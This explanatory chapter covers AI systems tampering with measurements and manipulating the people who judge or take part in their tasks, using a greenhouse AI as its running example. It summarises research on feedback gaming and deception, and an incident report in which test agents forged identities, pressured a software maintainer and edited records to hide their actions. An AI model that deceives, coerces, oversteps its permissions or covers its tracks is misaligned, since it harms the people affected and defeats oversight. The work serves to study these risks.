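*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into a test for language models. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the outcome. An *untrusted* example may have all positive measurements but a bad outcome, which makes it a *fake positive*. A *real positive* has all positive measurements and a good outcome.

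The detection techniques could use the texts and the measurements but not the true outcomes. To score a technique, the researchers paired real positives with fake ones and measured how often it rated the real one higher. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect detection scores 1.

One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that initially contains a diamond. The programs measure the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and check whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and replaces the functions that report the shine and the description. Each of the eight versions of this dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

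Another dataset contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking a bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI fakes all three. In a third dataset, the measurements test whether a text met a condition by looking for the edits that the condition should have triggered, although other conditions can trigger similar edits. The last dataset contains programs that pass all their tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function that is supposed to add two numbers might double the first one instead, and it would still pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

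The researchers first trained models to predict the measurements, then tried to find the true outcome in the models' internal activations. The table gives the models' score, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive. It also gives the result of the attempt to detect tampering.

| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Detecting the tampering |
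|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about profit | 0.91 | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
| Edited texts | 0.75 | The best technique clearly beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Program correctness | 0.80 | The baselines did better than the new techniques |

The researchers trained a model on the true outcomes to find the ceiling for each dataset. This model was nearly perfect on the stories, so the texts contained enough information to expose the tampering, but the techniques failed to extract it. For the diamonds, the paper's text puts all the techniques well below the ceiling, but its summary table shows four of them close to it.

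The technique that did best on the stories looks for evidence of failed tampering. If an AI fakes the bank's website but not the telephone call, the measurements disagree. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such examples, hoping it would also flag cases where the AI had faked every measurement. Another technique removes the part of the activations that encodes "all measurements positive", then trains a probe on the trusted examples. The probe can no longer rely on the measurements, so it may learn to detect the true outcome instead.

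A simpler probe, trained on the trusted stories without either of these steps, scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake successes above real ones. The grower could make the same mistake by training a reporter only on days when the thermometer works.

The models were small even for 2023, at 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers built the tampering into the data instead of training an AI to tamper. The edited texts and computer programs also lack the strong evidence that a failed tampering attempt could leave behind, which the researchers consider a serious departure from realism.

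### Later attempts

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors that look for unusual internal activity instead of a particular fact. The detectors flag cases that differ substantially from those in the training environment, so that people can investigate them. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may suit low-stakes uses but probably need further advances before high-stakes ones.

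Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got better results from a different test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then measured whether various techniques helped another language model guess the secret. The most effective techniques supplied the beginning of a reply and let the trained model continue it, which requires no access to its internal state. A planted secret that shapes many of a model's replies may be easier to extract than the model's estimate of one temperature, so these results do not show that the same techniques would reveal that a thermometer had been warmed.

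Two methods from 2026 train the model itself to reveal more. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* presents a model with evaluators of varying quality during training, aiming to elicit its knowledge of an ideal evaluator in later use. *Split Personality Training* trains an additional persona inside the model that can draw directly on the model's internal states. Earlier methods trained a separate decoder to interpret those states. Neither new method settles whether the model is a direct translator or a human simulator. A model that has learned to satisfy better and better evaluators might report the truth to an ideal one, or what a slightly more careful person would believe.

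Using any of these readings as a reward would also test it harder than using it to inspect a finished model. The benchmark's datasets were fixed, so no model could gain by changing a probe's output. If the greenhouse AI's reward came from a probe for warm air, training would favour any internal state that the probe classified as "warm", whether or not the air was warm.

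## Influencing the people who judge the work

The greenhouse AI's signal also includes the grower's weekly approval, which involves more steps than a thermometer reading. The grower has to look at the greenhouse, understand what they see, compare it with what they want, and be willing to say what they conclude. An AI that needs the approval could interfere with any of these steps.

### Four levers on a judge

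In each of the following cases, the greenhouse falls to 15 °C every night and the grower approves the week's work anyway.

- What the grower sees: the AI suggests visits at noon, when the sun alone brings the air to 22 °C, and leaves the night readings out of its report. Every reading in the report is correct.
- What the grower believes or feels: the report includes the night readings but blames them on a faulty logger. It also praises the grower's design of the greenhouse, and a flattered grower reads on less critically.
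- What the grower wants: over several weeks, the AI sends articles about slow-grown, low-energy vegetables, until the grower would rather have 15 °C than 22 °C.
- What the grower dares to say: the AI mentions that a failed review would restart the heating controls and leave the seedlings without heat for two nights in January. The grower knows that the nights are too cold and wants them warmer, but signs.

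A grower who has only seen the greenhouse at noon needs the missing readings. A grower who believes the story about the logger already has the readings but needs an electrician to test the logger. A frightened grower needs a way to report the cold so that the AI cannot see the report or punish the grower for it. It is much less clear what would help a grower who has come to prefer 15 °C, or whether that grower needs help.

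An AI doing its job properly also influences the people who judge its work. Its weekly report has to leave out most of the logged data, and it may have to tell them that a logger is faulty. A definition of manipulation therefore has to distinguish these normal duties from tricks.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation using four components: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

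An AI has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. The greenhouse AI has this incentive because its report can sway the grower's verdict. But an AI may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover it.

On one definition, a system has *intent* if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One possible test is whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose an AI has been omitting cold readings from its reports to a grower, and the grower starts reading the night log. If the AI then begins to include the readings but explain them away, its influence looks planned. If its reports stay the same, the omissions may have been an accident.

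*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *Harm* is harder to define. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. In persuasion, the person knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it. In coercion, they know about it but do not agree, and their judgement is left intact while every acceptable option except one is removed. A manipulated person does not know enough to agree or refuse. By this account, the warning about the seedlings is coercion. Here, "manipulation" also covers pressure, because a forced approval is as poor evidence about the air as one based on a false report.

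Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and it does not require a false statement. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real, recent crashes. The report with only noon readings works in the same way.

The definition is still imprecise in borderline cases. A grower might know that the AI is seeking approval without knowing how it chooses what to report, and there is no easy general rule for how much ignorance makes influence covert. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking bypass reasoning to some extent, but many people would not call them manipulative. Harm is partly a political question, because people disagree about which changes in a person's views are for the worse. It is also the least useful part of the definition for deciding whether a measurement still works. If the AI tricks a grower into approving a greenhouse that is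 in fact warm enough, the grower may suffer no harm, but the approval no longer depends on the air temperature.

### Training a model on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model on approval would teach it to manipulate people. Developers have a commercial reason to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free, instead of paying raters.

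The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual replies marked good or bad and does not need pairs of replies to compare. They repeated the following steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
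2. Another language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO trains the model on these examples, and the new version starts the next round.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except in the setting about advice, where the researchers found its portrayal too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead.

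| Setting | What wins a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling, drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket, room or table | Good news about the booking, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good mood later in the conversation, which follows if the user takes the action | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to act |
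| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking assistant is closest to the greenhouse AI, because it has a narrow task and the users who judge it see its messages but not its calls to the booking tool. Users tended to give the assistant a low rating when it mentioned an error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if it had not yet tried to book. It also learned to try to influence what users wanted, and not only what they believed, by raising doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

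Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because KTO finds new behaviour only by random sampling, and the highest-rated replies often went directly against the model's safety training. Three models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The reasoning almost never stopped the model from encouraging a harmful habit. The model nearly always justified the encouragement as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. In some of its reasoning, it openly favoured manipulating or deceiving the user. This looks like evidence of intent, but the researchers are cautious about it because a model's written reasoning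 may not reflect the process that produces its reply.

Williams and colleagues call these behaviors *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person, such as to their preferences. The false booking confirmation fits the first term well, since it exploits a user who cannot see the error without changing that user's standards. The doubts about New York are closer to tampering.

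### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

In those experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. The researchers considered this especially unrealistic for therapy-style talk, where many people would prefer a helpful but unwelcome truth. They therefore divided the users in that setting into two groups. Users in the first group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, and had background notes suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on it. Users in the second group rewarded good advice, and had notes suggesting that they made their own decisions.

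Even when only 2% of users belonged to the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This was the only way to earn the highest rating from both groups.

A short calculation shows why a rare kind of user is enough. Let p be the probability that the current user is vulnerable, g the rating the model gains from a harmful reply if so, and l the rating it loses if not. The harmful reply pays when

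p × g > (1 − p) × l

If g and l are equal, the model has an incentive to give a harmful reply only when p exceeds 50%. For a random user, p is only 2%, but a clue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others raises it above 50%. The background notes in the experiment were such a clue. Without one, the same model has no incentive to give a harmful reply.

This also explains why general tests can miss the behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

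A model can identify vulnerable users by clues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable, and the researchers varied how the model could recognise them. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from these colours than from descriptions of gullible people. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. A greenhouse AI that served many growers could likewise learn that those who reply after midnight approve anything, without any concept of tiredness.

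### Remedies that backfired

The researchers added ordinary safety examples to every round of training, but harmful behaviour remained common even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy-style conversations, the extra training improved the model's scores on the standard tests without reducing the harm, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was safer.

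The researchers also tried filtering the training data. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful, so that the model being trained could not learn from the user's approval of them. They tested several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that trained the model against the removed examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

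In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The filter did not prevent this even though it could see the failed calls and its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deception. It acted as a second judge, and the model found replies that satisfied both the filter and the original judge.

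The filter failed differently in therapy-style talk. It recognised overtly harmful conversations well and removed a large share of them, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits from the borderline conversations that remained. Checking each example separately did not prevent a harmful pattern from building up across them.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

No real people took part in these experiments, and parts of the simulation were unrealistic. The booking tool never worked. In the setting about advice, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. In most settings, the model's feedback also came from another copy of the model it had started from, so it may have found phrases that work better on Llama than they would on a person.

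Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. The 2% result strengthens this answer, because it shows that the behaviour can emerge when only a small minority of users give harmful feedback. But it does not show that real vulnerable people resemble the simulated ones, or that they would rate as consistently.

The booking result depends least on this assumption, because users don't have to be gullible to believe a confirmation when they can't see that the booking failed. Real users would eventually discover the lie, but a company that collects ratings at the end of each chat would already have trained the model on their positive ratings.

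### When the judges are real people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used real people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The questions came from QuALITY, a question-answering dataset, and APPS, a set of programming problems. In both, a computer could check whether an answer was correct. The researchers recruited expert evaluators from universities and the freelance platform Upwork.

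The study measured how often the answers were correct, how often evaluators approved them, how often evaluators were mistaken, and the *false positive rate*, which is the proportion of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. In the greenhouse example, this would be the proportion of cold weeks that the grower approves. To compare this rate before and after RLHF, the study used only questions that the model got wrong both times, so that a different set of mistakes could not explain an increase.

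If RLHF made the model better at convincing people, and not just better at the task, approval should rise more than correctness, and the evaluators should make more mistakes. The researchers found this on both datasets.

The model usually knows nothing about the individual paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on evaluators in general. Williams and colleagues therefore expect the results with real evaluators to understate what a model could do to users it knows more about.

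The problem has also appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Because the ratings were one of several changes, it is unclear how much they contributed.

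*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews later evidence that people's ratings reward the wrong things. In one study it cites, sycophantic models validated users more often than other people did in the same situations, yet users preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. In another, users gave favourable ratings to real conversations with the AI model Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions became less well matched to reality.

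### Reviewers who miss silent defects

A judge can approve bad work even when the AI has not tried to mislead them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

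The participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent experience with AI agents had no clear effect.

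Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one that failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. If growers behave the same way, one good week after a bad one might make them stop checking.

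The researchers planted these defects, and the agent did not choose them to exploit its reviewers, so the study measures how much an AI could get past a reviewer without any skill at manipulation. The tasks were also small, and the participants knew the checks were incomplete. A busy grower with 168 hours of readings to review each week may well do worse.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that such mistakes can feed back into training. A tired overseer might approve a weak plan that an alert one would reject, because the explanation reads well. If developers treat such approvals as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers will then review later plans less carefully, and their approvals will become even less informative. The system can thus exploit its reward channel through the human rater.

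They present this loop as a risk but do not measure it. A developer can test one link by planting known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. For example, the grower's business partner could slip a week of cold nights into the log and see whether the grower still approves it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game it.

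### Learning the goal directly

Better reviewers make manipulation harder, but the AI still has a reason to try. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs meant to remove that reason. In both, the AI treats the judge's feedback as evidence about the task and gains nothing by changing the conclusion it draws from that evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions do not affect the reward function the process is expected to learn.

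In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, Θ*, which it does not know. It begins with a probability for each possible function and updates these probabilities using data from the user, D:

P(Θ* | D) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(D | Θ*, S, A)

The last term is the *likelihood*, the probability that the user would provide this data if Θ* were the intended function, given the state of the world S and the agent's action A.

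Suppose the greenhouse AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the grower wants 22 °C and a 10% chance that the grower wants 15 °C. It keeps the greenhouse at 15 °C for a week and reports this honestly. A grower who wanted 15 °C would approve 90% of the time, and a grower who wanted 22 °C would approve 10% of the time. If the grower approves, the two possibilities become equally likely, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1.

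If the AI threatens the grower instead, both kinds of grower would sign, so the approval is no evidence either way and the probabilities stay at 90% and 10%. The AI gains nothing from the signature, since its reward depends on whether the air matches what the grower really wants. For the same reason, it gains nothing from flattery or false reports.

This requires the AI to know how threats and flattery affect approvals. It cannot learn this from experience alone, because it never observes Θ* or the true reward, so the designer has to specify the likelihood. A common choice assumes that people mostly act to serve their goals, with some random mistakes. That model does not describe a frightened grower. An AI using it would treat a forced approval as a free one and wrongly conclude that the grower may well want 15 °C. With a wrong likelihood, the AI could also dismiss a genuine correction as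 uninformative.

Direct learning also relies on versions of the three assumptions behind current-RF optimization. The data must affect the world only through the AI's actions, the reward must not depend on the data, and what the grower wants must not help predict what will happen in the greenhouse. The last assumption would fail if a grower who wanted 22 °C was more likely to repair the boiler.

Everitt and colleagues show that, if these assumptions hold, the AI's only possible instrumental goal for the grower's feedback is to make it more informative about what the grower wants. Even this goal may not be harmless, because better information can greatly increase the AI's expected reward. In the example, suppose that the AI can always reach the temperature it chooses. If it aims for 22 °C, it has a 90% chance of being right and gets an average reward of 0.9 a day. If it knew which temperature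 the grower wanted, it would get 1 a day. Over a 100-day season, knowing this would raise its expected reward from 90 to 100.

A reward that depends only on temperature does not penalize the AI for telephoning the grower at three in the morning. Everitt and colleagues give the more extreme example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Such an agent would need truthful answers, so it would not dictate what the grower says, but it might use threats to get them. A reward function that also covered the grower's comfort would discourage this, provided the AI already had enough information about what the grower found unpleasant.

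### Learning from what would have happened

The other design avoids having to specify how a manipulated person behaves. The agent estimates the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, π_safe, and tries to maximise that function. Everitt and colleagues call this a *counterfactual reward function*.

In the greenhouse, π_safe might be to send the grower the complete log each week and do nothing else. The AI predicts how the grower would have set the scoring program if it had followed π_safe. Flattering or threatening the grower may change the actual program, but it doesn't change this prediction. The AI therefore gains nothing by influencing the grower, except where the grower's real reactions help it make the prediction.

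On the board with rocks and diamonds, π_safe walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. The agent then gathers diamonds, even if its current program still rewards rocks.

The design assumes that the policy is harmless, that the agent can learn how the user's feedback comes about, and that this process works the same way in the real and the imagined case. A grower who has become suspicious or exhausted may no longer react as the AI's model predicts. Decoupled approval, a training method in which people judge an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, is also meant to keep the agent's behaviour from corrupting its feedback.

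A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that would not have occurred under the harmless policy, π_safe. Suppose the real AI repairs a vent, which reveals mould, and the grower lowers the target to 20 °C to control it. Nobody would have opened the vent under π_safe, so the AI may continue to aim for 22 °C, treating a good change as if it were the result of manipulation.

Both designs can require a lot of computation, but they let the agent plan for several possible goals at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these designs with the TI-ignoring design, which plans as if no change will happen. The agent would then have no reason to prevent the user from changing the learning process. If that process went wrong, the user could replace it with one that returns the reward function currently in the program.

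### When the AI changes what the judge wants

Direct learning assumes there is one fixed Θ* to discover. If the AI can change what the grower wants, someone has to decide whether Θ* refers to the old wants or the new ones. A counterfactual agent uses the wants the grower would have had under π_safe, but the designer had to choose that baseline. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why a person's behaviour cannot settle which wants to use.

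One way to model a person is as a pair, (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and can make any R fit it by choosing a suitable p. For example, a person who plays chess badly may be trying to win with little skill or trying to lose with great skill.

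Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here. Reversing both what a person wants and how they plan gives an explanation that fits the same behaviour and is about as simple. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to an agent that can *override* a person's preferences by methods ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. In the greenhouse, suppose the grower asked for 22 °C before the AI sent its articles and asks for 15 °C afterwards. At least three explanations fit:

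- The grower has reasoned well throughout and now really wants 15 °C.
- The AI has taken over the grower's choices, but by coincidence has made the grower choose what the grower now wants.
- The grower still wants 22 °C, and the AI has taken over the grower's choices.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing the grower for longer would not show which is true. The observer can rule out only a fourth explanation, that the grower still wants 22 °C and is still choosing well.

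This makes changed wants harder to detect than false beliefs. A grower who learns the true temperature from a second thermometer can withdraw a mistaken approval, and the withdrawal helps to show what the grower wanted all along. No similar instrument can check a want, and the person whose wants were changed is best placed to complain but sees no reason to.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an override by its *regret*, the difference between the best value the person could have achieved and the value their behaviour now brings:

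Regret = V*_R − V_R(new behaviour)

Suppose R gives the grower 1 for each day at 22 °C and the heating can supply a full season of 100 such days. A season at 15 °C then has a regret of 100. The same season has a regret of 0 under a reward function that favours 15 °C. The formula can therefore detect an override only after someone has decided which wants count. That decision requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a judgement about the person's goals or reasoning that cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

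The definition is also broader than the ordinary idea of overriding someone. It has no natural zero point, so an AI that fails to help a person become perfectly rational counts as overriding them. An AI that leaves the grower to make the usual mistakes would be overriding the grower under this definition. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet represent mental integrity or self-determination.

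An agent that is nearly certain of the original wants may still have reason to override them. Suppose the best it can do for a grower who wants warmth is 85 warm days. It could instead induce a taste for tidy weekly reports, which it can satisfy completely for a value of 100, at a cost of only a tenth of a warm day. Let ε be the probability it gives to the view that the new taste is what counts. The override has an expected value of

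ε × 100 + (1 − ε) × 84.9

With ε at 1%, this is about 85.05, slightly more than the 85 from leaving the grower alone. The agent can search for whichever new want is easiest to satisfy, so even a small doubt about which wants count can make an override worthwhile. An agent that gave no weight to induced wants would avoid this, but it would also ignore a grower who had changed their mind after a good argument.

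Information beyond a person's current behaviour can help. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The grower's answer from before the articles would be somewhat informative, but by the second answer the AI may already have changed what the grower wants. Another approach compares the person with an estimate of how they would have changed without the system. Neighbours who grow the same crops without an AI might provide that estimate. But if half of them have also moved to 15 °C because of fuel prices, the comparison cannot show whether this grower changed because of the prices or the articles.

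## Influencing people who are part of the task

When the greenhouse AI lied to the fuel supplier, the greenhouse still reached 22 °C and the log was accurate. People can be part of a task without judging it. They may control something the AI needs, as the supplier does. The AI may have to predict their behaviour, or its task may be to produce a certain state of mind in them. In all these cases an accurate signal can reward manipulation, so there is no error for a better sensor or a better-informed judge to correct.

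People can be part of a task in this way without judging it. They may control something the AI needs, as the supplier does. The AI may have to predict their behaviour, or its task may be to produce a particular state of mind in them. In all these cases an accurate signal can reward manipulation, so there is no error for a better sensor or a better-informed judge to correct.

### People as means and obstacles

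The path from the AI to its reward through the supplier also runs through the intended result:

- action → supplier → fuel → air → log → reward

The grower cannot stop the AI from influencing the supplier, because the AI must do so to order fuel. It can influence the supplier with an honest order or with a lie.

Suppose an honest request for early delivery succeeds 60% of the time and an invented emergency 90%, and that the greenhouse will be too cold without the fuel. Lying then raises the expected reward for that day from 0.6 to 0.9. The risk of getting caught was a reason not to warm the thermometer, because the grower docked the reward. But if the supplier discovers the lie a week later, the AI keeps its reward because the greenhouse stayed warm. Discovery reduces the AI's future reward only if the supplier becomes less helpful, which gives a regular supplier some protection and an electrician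 who comes once almost none.

The same reasoning applies to people who could obstruct the task. If a neighbour is about to complain to the council about the fans, the AI could buy quieter fans or send a letter that hints at ruinous legal costs. The cheaper and more reliable option would score better. The grower could reduce the reward for lies and threats, but someone would have to read the AI's messages to find them. That person would be judging the AI, which would give it a reason to mislead them.

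The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a real case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

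In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

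The maintainer had no influence on the agent's score. According to AISI, the agent acted this way to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Its edits after the challenge are the kind of adaptation that makes influence look planned.

It is hard to infer how often this would happen elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation,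 the incident is weaker evidence of a readiness to deceive people, though the maintainer faced the same pressure either way.

### People as what is predicted

A recommender that earns its score by predicting clicks can learn what its users like, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Two paths lead from a recommendation to the score:

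- recommendation → click → score
- recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → later score

The clicks are real on both paths, but on the second the recommender may have changed who its users are, for example by showing inflammatory stories that drive moderate readers away and leave a more uniform audience. It may also have changed what individual users like. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more accurate afterwards, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

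Some systems are designed to cause shifts of this kind. When a program warns drivers of a collision and they brake, its prediction turns out false, but the program has prevented the collision as its designers intended.

A forecaster can also make its predictions come true. Krueger and colleagues mention one that drives up the value of an asset it holds by publicly predicting a rise. Suppose that all the growers in a valley ask an AI each week whether fuel will run short, and score it by how often it is right. If it forecasts enough fuel, nobody hoards, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. If it forecasts a shortage, the growers rush to order, and fuel runs short 95% of the time. The AI scores best by forecasting a shortage every week. Its record would look excellent because it doesn't include what would have happened after the other forecast.

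### When a learner finds the incentive

A system will not necessarily use a path that appears in a diagram. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A recommender that learns only from the next click has an incentive to reshape its users, but the incentive is hidden because its training does not connect today's recommendation with next month's clicks.

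They built a simple test of this. At each step, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. Raising the prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the loss one step later. This lowers the total expected loss over the two steps if σ² is above 0.25, but only a learner that takes the next step into account has an incentive to do it.

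Learners passed this test under ordinary training but could fail at high rates when the researchers added *population-based training*. This method runs several learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies their settings. Each learner still optimized only for the current step, but those that happened to predict high had smaller losses by the end of an interval, so population-based training copied them.

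A company that tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one that gets the most clicks selects in much the same way. The company could end up with a version that changes people's interests, even if none of its engineers wanted that and no version plans ahead.

In a simulated news service, recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those without it. They also changed the user base more for the same level of performance. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it does not benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

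A learner that looks ahead does not need an outer process to reveal the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a media recommender with standard Q-learning, which values future rewards, and the recommender learned to change its users' preferences. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, it learned to polarise users with early recommendations and then cater to the polarisation with later ones, which succeeded more consistently.

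### Do deployed recommenders do this?

Neither experiment shows whether real users would change in this way, because the researchers wrote the simulated users and made them changeable. Krueger and colleagues state that they built the shift into their news service, and that their result is about how much the training method increases it. Kasirzadeh and Evans go further. They think their causal model may represent a large subset of the leading recommender systems, and they want the people who design and deploy such systems to take user tampering seriously.

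If they are right about the model, the incentive exists in many real services, but it could still be hidden. Krueger and colleagues note that developers commonly hide it by training offline, on data already collected, so that the system cannot learn how its own choices change people. They think this protection may be brittle, since a developer who does not know about the incentive may expose it with a seemingly harmless change to the training method.

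To test whether a recommender's incentive to influence users is changing their interests, researchers could run two versions of the same service on similar users, one that learns from long-term results and one that does not. If interests drifted further under the first version, and in the direction that makes clicks easier to predict, the incentive would be a good explanation. Simply observing that real users become more extreme is weaker evidence, because people's interests change for many reasons and a recommender with no revealed incentive can polarise its audience by accident.

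### People as the result

Suppose the grower gives the AI another narrow task, to keep the ten crop pickers content. Each week the pickers honestly rate their contentment from 0 to 100. The AI could raise the ratings by heating the break room or arranging better shifts, but it could also drive out the pickers who complain. If six pickers answer 90 and four answer 40, the average is 70. Driving out the four raises the average to 90 without making anyone happier.

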